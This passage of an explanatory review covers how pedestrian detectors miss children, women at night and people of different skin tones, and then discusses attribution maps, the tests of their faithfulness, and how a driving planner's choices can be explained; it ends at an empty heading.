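*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compares how often 33 detection methods miss different groups of people in the INRIA Person Dataset, which shows people in streets and other urban places but was not recorded from cars. Brandão took the methods' results from a public benchmark and labelled the test images himself as child or adult and male or female. On average, the methods missed children about 1.3 times as often as adults, and all of the 24 best methods missed children more often. Most methods also missed women more often than men, but that difference was not statistically significant.

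Only about 41 (7%) of the 589 people in Brandão's test were children, and most of the methods predated deep learning. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues (not the Ego-MLP team) tested eight neural-network detectors on 591 children and 19,524 adults. The images came from BDD100K, the German dataset CityPersons, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently judged age and gender from each pedestrian's appearance, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The test included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion.

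These are the miss rates across all the images. The first four detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four are designed for pedestrians:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
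| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

The difference averages 20.1 points and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it does not depend on a single detector or dataset.

A developer who wanted the smallest gap would choose CSP, which misses half of all children. Faster R-CNN has a larger gap but misses about a quarter of them. In a similar case, Brandão found that the best detector overall missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the next-best detector. The gap shows which group bears more of the risk, but a safety case also needs the miss rate for children.

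The detectors missed both children and adults more often at night than by day. The average miss rate rose from 41.3% to 63.2% for children and from 18.8% to 37.7% for adults, so the gap between the two groups widened by only three percentage points.

The pedestrian detectors' average age gap was almost the same in dry weather (21.3 points) and in rain (21.6 points). Three of the detectors had a statistically significant gap in dry weather but not in rain. All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 children, too few for even a fairly large gap to reach significance.

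### Women at night, and a disputed skin-tone gap

By day, the eight detectors missed women and men almost equally often. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight. Li and colleagues did not isolate a cause. It could be women's shorter average height, but only if height matters more in poor light, because otherwise the gap would also appear by day. It could also be clothing.

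For skin tone, Li and colleagues used the existing BDD100K labels, whose totals match those of Wilson and colleagues' training set. On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people. The detectors with statistically significant gaps missed more of the lighter-skinned group. This does not necessarily contradict Wilson and colleagues' result, because Li and colleagues counted a person as found at an overlap of 50%, and Wilson and colleagues had also seen almost no gap at that threshold.

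*Bias Behind the Wheel* first appeared in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, which reported a skin-tone gap, and had its present title by April 2024. The first version attracted a lot of attention. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classifies the findings on children and dark-skinned people as a hazard. The revised abstract no longer reports a skin-tone gap and does not explain the change. The average gap depends on which detectors are included, because RetinaNet missed lighter-skinned people more often by 3.9 points, while CSP missed darker-skinned people more often by 3.4. The later figures supersede the 2023 headlines as evidence on skin tone.

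The later figures do not rule out a gap among people who are hard to see. Annotators can label skin tone only when they can see it, so the studies leave out many small or badly lit pedestrians, for whom contrast with the background might matter most. The gender labels have a similar problem. Detectors missed 24% of all adults but only 20% of those labeled as men and 22% of those labeled as women, presumably because the people whose gender annotators couldn't tell were also harder to detect.

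### Pose and hidden joints

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how pedestrians stand and which parts of them are visible, so they didn't have to guess who people are. Their dataset, from 31 European cities, contains 194,909 pedestrians with the positions of 17 joints marked. A program used the joint positions to work out whether a person's legs were together or apart and whether the elbows were bent. The dataset also recorded which way each person faced. They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a newer general detector.

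The detectors did worse on people who had their legs together, had straight elbows, or were seen from the side. The side view matters because pedestrians crossing in front of a car are usually seen that way, as the child from behind the van would be.

Pedestrians were harder to detect when their legs were hidden than when their head was. With ALFNet at a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden and about 4 points higher when the left eye was hidden. These figures are not directly comparable, because an eye counts as hidden even when the person is facing away with their whole body in view, while a hidden ankle often means that a parked car covers much of the legs.

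With so many pedestrians, even trivial gaps are statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also calculated Cohen's $h$, a measure of the size of a gap that does not depend on the number of people:

$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{MR_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{MR_2}\right)$$

They treat 0.6 or more as high impact. On this scale, Faster R-CNN's gap between children and adults in Li and colleagues' test is 0.61, and the average gap between women and men at night is 0.07.

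### Is scarce training data to blame?

Driving datasets contain few children. Brandão points out that this is partly because many are in school when researchers collect the data. But children are smaller than adults, and they run, bend down and play, so they might be harder to detect even with balanced data. Li and colleagues attribute the detection gap between children and adults to size, because both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have smaller bounding boxes. This correlation makes size a likely cause, but it does not show how much of the gap is due to size.

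To find out, a researcher can sort people by their height in pixels and compare children with adults of the same height. If $w_s$ is the share of children who fall into size band $s$, the adjusted gap is

$$\Delta = \sum_s w_s\left(MR_{\text{child},s} - MR_{\text{adult},s}\right)$$

Suppose 80% of children and 40% of adults are small in the image, and the rest are large. The detector misses 45% of small children and 35% of small adults, but only 15% of large children and 10% of large adults. The overall miss rates are then 39% for children and 20% for adults, a gap of 19 points. Using the children's mix of sizes for both groups, the adjusted gap is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$ points, so size accounts for the other 10.

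The researcher can divide the bands further by light and occlusion, as long as enough children remain in each. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a simple version of this approach, repeating their comparisons on people at least 110 pixels tall. In a simulator, a researcher can place different figures in the same spot and change only the weather. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examines confounding factors in bad weather and uses the CARLA simulator.

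Comparing children and adults who appear the same size in the image helps identify the cause of a difference in detection but understates the danger to children. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away appears as tall as a 1.75-metre adult about 29 metres away. The car has much less time to stop for the child, so a safety assessment should compare children and adults at the same distance.

Neither occlusion nor darkness seems to explain the skin-tone gap in detection that Wilson and colleagues found. When they removed partly hidden people, the gap at 75% overlap grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. With a detector trained on BDD100K, the gap remained in daytime images but reversed at night, where the data included only 15 darker-skinned people.

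Any gap left after such checks could still come from labelling errors rather than a scarcity of children in the training data. Labellers may have missed more children than adults in the training images, or the age labels used in the test may be wrong. If annotators mistake small, blurred adults for children, they move hard cases into the children's group and exaggerate the gap. The two annotators in Li and colleagues' study agreed closely, but they could have made the same mistake.

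Testing directly whether the balance of the training data matters requires retraining the detectors. Li and colleagues checked the effect of imbalance by removing up to 80% of the adults from their test images, and the age gap persisted. But they didn't retrain the detectors, so this result doesn't show whether the training data caused the gap. YOLOX missed 42.47% of the children in every test because neither the children nor the network had changed.

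Wilson and colleagues did retrain a detector. Their training set had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so they multiplied the training error on darker-skinned people by a weight $\alpha$ to make it count for more. These are the average precision scores at 75% overlap, averaged over ten training runs:

| Weight $\alpha$ | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Gap |
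|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Reweighting improved detection for both skin-tone groups, but most of the gap remained. Everyone with a skin-tone label was large and clear in the image, so the extra weight may have taught the detector to draw better boxes around large pedestrians of any skin tone. Wilson and colleagues also explain that having too little data on a group can cause two problems. The group gets little weight in training, and its few examples may not show enough variety to learn from. Reweighting addresses only the first problem.

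The same experiment suggests that under-represented groups do not always have higher miss rates. With no extra weight, the detector scored 90.2 for lighter-skinned people and 89.9 for darker-skinned people at 50% overlap, despite the imbalance. A network may be able to apply what it learns about adults' outlines across skin tones, but a running child has a different outline, so a shortage of children in the training data could do more harm.

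A better test for children would be to train the same detector several times, with more children in the training data each time but the same total number of pedestrians, and evaluate every version on the same test images. A parallel series could add adults who appear just as small in the image. If adding these adults reduced the miss rate for children equally well, the data would have lacked pedestrians who appear small, not children in particular. The result affects what the developer should collect, because distant adults are much easier to record than children in the road.

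Li and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to brighten images or raise their contrast before detection. They base this on the smaller gaps they found in daylight. But daylight lets the camera capture more detail, and editing a dark image cannot restore detail that the camera never captured.

### From a missed frame to a crash

These studies tested research detectors on single camera images. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* quotes Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, as saying that manufacturers are very likely to have the same problem because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Her claim has some support, since YOLOX belongs to a family of detectors that the Chinese driving platform Apollo uses. But manufacturers can retrain such a detector on their own recordings and combine it with lidar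 or radar. The results therefore can't be used to estimate a manufacturer's miss rates by age, but they are a good reason to ask for them.

Brandão also notes that a moving car gets many chances to see the same person. If the car processes ten images a second and each miss is independent of the last, Faster R-CNN's miss rates of 26% for children and 5% for adults mean that it would detect a child 0.035 seconds after she became visible, on average, and an adult after 0.005 seconds. In the example of the child 7.5 metres ahead, an extra 0.03 seconds means the car hits her at about 6 km/h instead of stopping just short.

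In practice, misses in consecutive images are correlated, because a child who is small and badly lit in one image will look much the same in the next. If the detector misses her for an extra 0.2 seconds, the car hits her at 17 km/h. Two detectors with the same miss rate for children can therefore pose very different risks, depending on whether their misses are scattered or consecutive. To measure this, a developer needs recordings of whole encounters, with the time between when any part of each child first becomes visible and when the detector first detects her, and the same measurement for adults at the same distances.

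## How is a detection traced to parts of the image, and can the trace be trusted?

Developers use attribution maps to find out what a detector responds to when it finds someone, which miss rates for children and adults do not show. A map gives each pixel or lidar point a number for its contribution to one output, usually shown as colours laid over the scene. Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainable AI an essential tool for safe and trustworthy driving systems, partly because it helps people inspect, debug and audit a model. A map can only help with this if it is faithful to the model, and tests of faithfulness have had mixed results.

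### Gradients

Suppose a detector gives a confidence score of 0.9 to a box around a child crossing a street at night. The simplest attribution method calculates how much the score $S$ would change if any one pixel of the image $x$ became slightly brighter. This is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

The gradient can be close to zero for an important pixel if the score has levelled off. For example, a score might depend only on the brightness $x$ of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by the rule $S = \min(1, 2x)$. If the pixel is white, darkening it slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero even though the score depends entirely on that pixel.

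A method called integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, which represents the absence of evidence. It averages the gradients along the way from the baseline to the real image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for a single pixel $i$ comes to

$$E_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + t\,(x - x')\Big)\,dt$$

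With a black baseline, the gradient in the example is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the pixel gets credit for the whole score. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, the gradient is 0 along the whole path and the pixel gets no credit.

A black baseline would be a poor choice for an image of a child in a black coat. The term $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the coat receives no attribution even if the detector would have missed the child without it.

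Other gradient methods are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels. Such a layer consists of many grids, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid $A^k$ by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the score with respect to that grid, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part:

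$$E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is coarse. If the layer divides a 640-pixel-wide image into 20 columns, each cell is 32 pixels wide, and a distant child may fit inside one. Grad-CAM also explains the score for a class, such as "pedestrian", rather than for each of the ten pedestrians a detector may report in one image. *PIEDet* (2026) describes ODAM, a later gradient method that produces a separate map for each detected object.

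### Hiding parts of the image

Another method hides parts of the image and runs the detector again to find out which parts a detection depends on. The best-known version for detectors is D-RISE, which the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes step by step. D-RISE covers copies of the image with random masks, runs the detector on each copy, and compares the new boxes with the original one. It then combines the masks into a map, giving more weight to those under which the detector still found the object.

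The comparison has to reflect both the position of the new box and the detector's confidence in it. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, writes it as

$$f(x) = \max_b \big(\text{IoU}(b, b_0) \times s\big)$$

where $b_0$ is the original box, $b$ is any new box of the same class, $s$ is the confidence of the new box, and IoU is the overlap between the two boxes. With $N$ masks $M_i$, each of which leaves any given cell visible with probability $p$, the map is

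$$E_{\text{D-RISE}} = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask blanks out the hidden cells. If a mask leaves the child's head and shoulders visible and the detector returns a box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5, every visible cell in that mask gets a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the detector finds nobody, the visible cells get a score of 0. After thousands of masks, the cells that the detection depends on have the highest average scores.

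D-RISE works on any detector and needs no access to its parameters, which suits an outside assessor. But it is slow, because each map takes thousands of runs of the detector. Florez-Zela used 2,000 masks per map and regards the method as suitable for offline or periodic audits.

### Sharing credit between regions

Two regions of an image may affect the detection score more together than either does alone, so a method needs a rule for dividing the credit. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide it by averaging what each region adds to the score over every order in which the regions could be revealed.

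Suppose the score for a child on a crosswalk is 0.1 with both her silhouette and the crosswalk hidden, 0.6 with only the silhouette visible, 0.3 with only the crosswalk visible, and 0.9 with both. Here is what each region adds:

| Order of revealing | Silhouette adds | Crosswalk adds |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, then crosswalk | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Crosswalk, then silhouette | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

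The two values add up to 0.8, which is the whole difference between the score with nothing visible and the score with everything visible.

For any number of regions, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{Q \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|Q|!\,(|F| - |Q| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(Q \cup \{i\}) - v(Q)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all regions, $v(Q)$ is the score when only the regions in $Q$ are visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those regions come before $i$. Twenty regions have more than a million combinations. *TRACE-TS* (2026), which applies the formula to data from activity sensors, therefore estimates the values with a program called KernelSHAP.

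The crosswalk's 0.25 contribution to the detection score may matter for safety. If the developer discards boxes that score below 0.7, the detector finds this child on the crosswalk but would miss her without it, because her score would drop to 0.6. This assumes that hiding the crosswalk in the image affects the score as much as its absence from a real street would.

### What replaces the hidden part

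A program that removes a region from an image has to fill the space with something. Suppose the developer in the crosswalk example blacks out the child along her exact outline. The black shape still resembles a person, so the score might be 0.4 with both regions blacked out and 0.7 with only the crosswalk visible. If the score stays at 0.6 with only the child visible and 0.9 with both visible, the Shapley value of the child's region falls to 0.2 and the crosswalk's rises to 0.3. The crosswalk now appears to matter more than the child, although the original image and the detector haven't changed.

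Developers can instead replace the region with a blurred copy, or have a generative model paint in an empty street. Painting in an empty street comes closest to showing how the detector would have responded if the child had not been there, which is what a safety engineer wants to know. But the generative model may leave artifacts that the detector responds to.

The size and number of the hidden patches also affect the map. A coarse mask cannot separate the child's head from her shoulders. If the masks hide so much that the detector never finds her, or so little that it always does, the map contains no information.

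### Maps for lidar

*FFAM* (2024) explains that methods that smooth a map between neighbouring pixels cannot be applied directly to lidar data, because it consists of scattered points. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) adapted D-RISE by grouping the points into 20-centimetre cubes and randomly removing whole cubes, 3,000 times per scan. Distant objects have fewer points, so the program keeps a larger share of distant cubes to make the detector more likely to find them. Processing one scan took about 50 seconds on a single graphics card.

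The head and shoulders were the most important area for detecting pedestrians in every detector compared. A developer can therefore test a detector on people whose head and shoulders are hard to see, such as a child under an umbrella.

The maps also helped to explain false detections. A detector called PointPillars relied heavily on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly, and it mistook a trailer with a plate for a car. It also mistook a dumpster for a vehicle, and the map highlighted the dumpster's top rear edge. Schinagl and colleagues think the detector took this edge for a roof rail. This is an interpretation, because the map shows only where the important points are, not what the detector took them for. *PIEDet* makes the same criticism of maps in general and proposes a detector built to be explainable from the start.

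PointPillars sometimes detected an object even after the researchers had removed every point inside its box. According to the maps, these detections came from distinctive gaps in the points on the surrounding ground. A developer would be unlikely to discover this from accuracy figures alone.

A map for one detector may not apply to another. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) used integrated gradients on lidar scans of cars. Its maps for the PointPillars detector tended to highlight the left corner of a car, while those for the SECOND detector tended to highlight an L-shaped area. The user must also choose a base point for the calculation, so the baseline problem applies to lidar too.

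### Which sensor contributed

Many cars combine cameras with lidar or radar, and a developer may want to know which sensor a detection depended on. Treating each sensor as a region makes exact Shapley values practical to compute, since three sensors have only eight combinations. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) instead splits the network's prediction into a part for each sensor. It also tested how well the methods keep the sensors' contributions separate when one sensor's data is replaced. For a camera and lidar together, the correlation was about 0.7 with Shapley values alone and about 0.9 when they were combined with the new method.

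*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and Yuan, 2026) recorded which sensors detected each of about 400,000 objects in nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo's dataset, then calculated Shapley values separately for different distances from the car. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where designers usually rely on lidar. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Objects behind the car depended more on lidar than those in front.

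Averaging over all distances would have hidden these patterns. A developer could use them to decide which objects to test with one sensor blocked. But the patterns describe large groups of objects and do not show which sensor a particular car needed to detect a particular child.

### Deleting the marked pixels

Deleting the pixels that a faithful map ranks highest should make the detector's score fall quickly. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from most to least important, records the score at each step and calculates the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area indicates a more faithful map. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

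Schinagl and colleagues ran a deletion test on their lidar maps. Detections worsened much faster when they removed the highest-ranked points than when they removed points at random, and more slowly when they removed the lowest-ranked points. The maps therefore contained real information about the detector.

Florez-Zela compared D-RISE and EigenCAM on 600 pedestrians from PIE and JAAD, two datasets recorded from moving cars. EigenCAM marks the strongest pattern of activity in a layer, regardless of which object the user wants explained. The average area was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM. The test probably favored D-RISE, which builds its maps by hiding parts of the image, as the test does.

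The main flaw of deletion tests is that an image with areas blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the child is gone or because the blacked-out areas confuse the detector. Florez-Zela accepts this limitation and interprets only how the score drops differ between areas, not their absolute sizes. Developers could retrain the detector on images with blacked-out areas, but they would then be testing a map of a different network.

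The result also depends on the detector's score before any deletion. A detection that starts at 0.2 cannot have a large area under its curve, however bad the map is. In Florez-Zela's audit, the correlation between the starting score and the area was between 0.70 and 0.82 for D-RISE. In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for low-confidence detections and 0.200 for high-confidence ones. Weak detections, such as a half-hidden child at night, have small areas mainly because their scores started low, so the small areas are not good evidence that the maps are most faithful for these detections.

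Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections with similar starting scores. The maps for PIE were still less faithful than those for JAAD for mid-range scores, with a gap of 0.048 in area for scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The detector was the same in both cases, so a developer who has validated a map method in one city should validate it again in each new city. The audit covered only one detector, and differences in the pedestrians' size or lighting may explain part of the gap.

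Rankings of saliency-map methods can also be unreliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that measures of faithfulness for image classifiers can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent with one another. A developer who chose the top-ranked method on one measure might have chosen a different method using another measure.

### Scrambling the network

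A map can look convincing only because it traces the outlines of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrawing the map each time. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflected its training should have changed.

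Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomized, although the positive and negative values were mixed up. The formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so shapes from the image appear in the map.

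"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes networks trained on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel's contribution to the output, still produced a map showing a recognisable digit. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. A map that clearly outlines a child is therefore not evidence that the detector has learned what children look like.

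*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests on three detectors with four gradient methods. It scored the maps on six visual criteria, such as whether a map still traced edges after scrambling. All four methods scored 7 with the newest detector, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 with an older one, SSD. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 because a checkerboard pattern dominated its maps, while integrated gradients scored 5.

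They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the map method. One reason is that guided backpropagation alters the gradient only at ReLU units. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there the method gives the plain gradient. The scores come from visual judgements of 15 detections in everyday photographs, so they are weak evidence about any particular driving system, but they give a manufacturer good reason to run the test on its own detector.

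### Objections to the scrambling test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images. If an image contains one prominent object, the maps of trained and random networks may both highlight it. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, since it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

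*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise does very well in the test. The usual measure of similarity depends on how much two maps vary together, and random noise does not vary with anything. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients.

They also point out that scrambling starts at the output end, so the early layers keep what they learned. If those layers don't respond to a smooth road surface, the road cannot affect the output of the scrambled later layers. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, with the road unmarked both before and after scrambling.

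Binder and colleagues ran their own test, which replaced regions with blurred copies to keep the images more natural. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, reversing the ranking from the scrambling test. They object to using the scrambling test as the only criterion for choosing a method, but do not dispute that a good map should depend on the network's parameters.

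The original concern is best supported for methods that alter the gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unaltered was sensitive to scrambling, including one that approximates Shapley values.

Researchers have since improved both the maps and the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the method that multiplies the gradient by the image. With this change, the outline of a bird disappears from the map when any layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a map can change for reasons other than faithfulness.

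A later version of the test, which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied to satellite and aerial images, measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

Here $\xi$ is the complexity of the map. A method that always output noise would produce maps of almost the same complexity in both cases and score close to zero, so it could no longer rank first.

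### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that a detector relies on street lamps can check whether the map highlights lamps. Finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of is much harder. To test whether maps help, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained networks to rely on shortcuts. In one case the network estimated age from X-rays of hands, and they added a small hospital tag to every training image of the youngest group. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to images of other groups switched the network's answer to the youngest group more than 85% of the time.

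When the X-ray contained the tag, the maps marked it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But maps of a normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A developer could therefore see the tag marked on a map and wrongly conclude that the network relied on it.

On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no usable warning. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, but a person cannot tell from a difference in shading that a tag is missing. The methods also failed to reliably reveal a shortcut based on background blur, even on images that contained the blur. In driving, the graininess of night images could be a similar shortcut, because it has no location for a map to mark.

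The researchers then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the classifiers with shortcuts a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only people who were warned and used a different method, which tests for concepts the user names, tended to reject those classifiers.

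Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple artificial images. They then trained a classifier to tell from a map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on maps from new networks. The classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images that did not contain the shortcut.

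This answers the claim that the information is missing, but it does not yet give developers a way to find unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. A developer who could build such networks for street lamps would already suspect the lamps and could test the detector directly by darkening them.

Adebayo and colleagues advise using maps to check a specific suspicion about something visible. The developer should draw maps for images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the output the shortcut is thought to produce. For the lamps, this means mapping the "pedestrian" score on night images with lit pavement. Since a normal network's map may also mark the pavement, the developer still has to change the lighting and run the detector again.

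### Whether maps help people predict errors

If a map explains a network, people who have seen it should be better at predicting what the network will do. The evidence that maps help in this way is weak. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) showed 50 people maps for photographs with captions written on them, and asked whether the photograph or the caption had influenced the network more. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

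Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) obtained a somewhat better result in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Saliency maps helped their participants notice some of the features that a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Prediction is the harder task and the one that matters for safety, because a reviewer has to anticipate where a detector will fail.

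*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such experiments, found no convincing evidence that maps help people with simple image classification, and inconsistent results even when the task required understanding which image features mattered. It describes maps as valuable for detecting bias, but that is hard to reconcile with the median rating of 3 that people with SmoothGrad maps gave to faulty classifiers. An engineer who has worked with one pedestrian detector for months might do better than these participants, but this would have to be tested.

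### From one image to the next

A map can show that a detector relied on the wrong part of a particular image. If the map marks the lit pavement beside a child, and the box around the child disappears when an engineer darkens the pavement, the detection depended on the light. The edited image proves this, so the map does not have to be faithful in general. One such case is enough to justify looking for others.

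A map that marks the child is much weaker evidence, because it applies only to that image. The same detector may respond to something else when she wears a dark coat or stands between two lamps. If 300 faithful maps from randomly chosen night-time encounters all marked the child, they would support a claim that the detector responds to something else in fewer than about 1% of the encounters where it finds the child, by the same calculation as for misses in a test set. The claim would hold only for streets and conditions like those in the sample.

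Such a sample would also leave out the most dangerous cases, those in which the detector misses someone, because D-RISE and similar methods can only explain a detection. Florez-Zela began with 6,000 pedestrians from each dataset and accepted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, but still had to exclude 27% of those in PIE and 21% of those in JAAD because the detector didn't produce a sufficiently accurate box. To find out why a detector missed a child, a developer can change the scene step by step, for example by adding light or moving the van, until the detector finds her.

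## How can a planner's choice be explained?

A detector either finds the child or misses her, but a planner picks one path out of many. An explanation therefore has to account for why the planner preferred that path. For example, an engineer may want to know why the car slowed to 25 km/h when 15 was also possible, or why it began to slow half a second late. The attribution methods used for detectors can help if the score they explain is the difference between the planner's ratings of two trajectories:

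$$S = r_{\text{brake}} - r_{\text{continue}}$$

A map explaining a planner's choice to brake marks the parts of the scene that led the planner to score braking higher than driving on. Like a detector's map, it needs to be tested by changing those parts and seeing whether the scores change.

### Steering networks and attention

Early end-to-end models often produced only a steering angle from a camera image, which made their attribution maps easy to check. An engineer draws the map, moves the marked parts of the image 20 pixels to the right and runs the network again. If the network steers by those parts, the angle should change almost as much as when the whole image moves, and moving everything else should change it very little. The edited image has seams where the parts were cut out, so the network may be reacting partly to those. The test also can't explain why a car braked, because a steering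 angle leaves out speed.

Many later networks contain attention layers, which compute a weight for each region of the scene and pass on a weighted sum of the regions' features:

$$v = \sum_k a_k u_k, \qquad \sum_k a_k = 1$$

Here $u_k$ is what the network has computed about region $k$ and $a_k$ is the region's weight. Developers can draw the weights as a map without extra computation, and the weights are part of the network's calculation. But a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. Suppose the van gets a weight of 0.7 and the child 0.1, while the feature that leads to braking has a value of 0.2 for the van and 5 for the child. The van then contributes 0.14 to the sum and the child 0.5, so the map highlights the van and barely shows the child, although she accounts for most of the braking.

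The remedy is to test each region that the attention map highlights. The engineer hides the regions one at a time, reruns the network each time and keeps only those whose removal changes the steering or the speed. This removes false positives, but it can't add a region that the map never highlighted, like the child's.

### Objects, predicted paths and costs

Some planners produce readable intermediate results, such as a list of objects, a predicted path for each road user and a cost for each candidate trajectory. Costs are particularly useful because they are supposed to be the grounds for the choice. In the simplest design, the planner adds up several weighted costs and takes the trajectory with the lowest total. When the child comes into view beside the van, they might look like this:

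| Candidate | Collision risk | Discomfort | Lost time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to 30 km/h | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Brake gently | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Brake hard | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The planner braked hard because the lower collision risk outweighed the extra discomfort and lost time by 0.5. An investigator can see that with a slightly higher weight on comfort, the planner would have braked gently and the car could have hit the child.

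Explaining a planner's choice by its summed costs is faithful if the planner does choose by that sum and each cost measures what its name suggests. Neither is guaranteed when the costs are learned. A cost fitted to human driving may be high near parked vans because human drivers slow down there, even when no one is behind the vans. If the developer labels that cost "collision risk", the label is a guess about what the cost measures.

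The planning layers of an end-to-end model may not use the model's list of detected objects. A child in the road can then appear on the list without affecting the trajectory, and the car can brake for her even if the list omits her. An engineer can test whether the list matters by deleting the child from it and rerunning the planning layers. If the trajectory stays the same, the list played no part in it and is useful only as a check on perception.

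### Changed scenes

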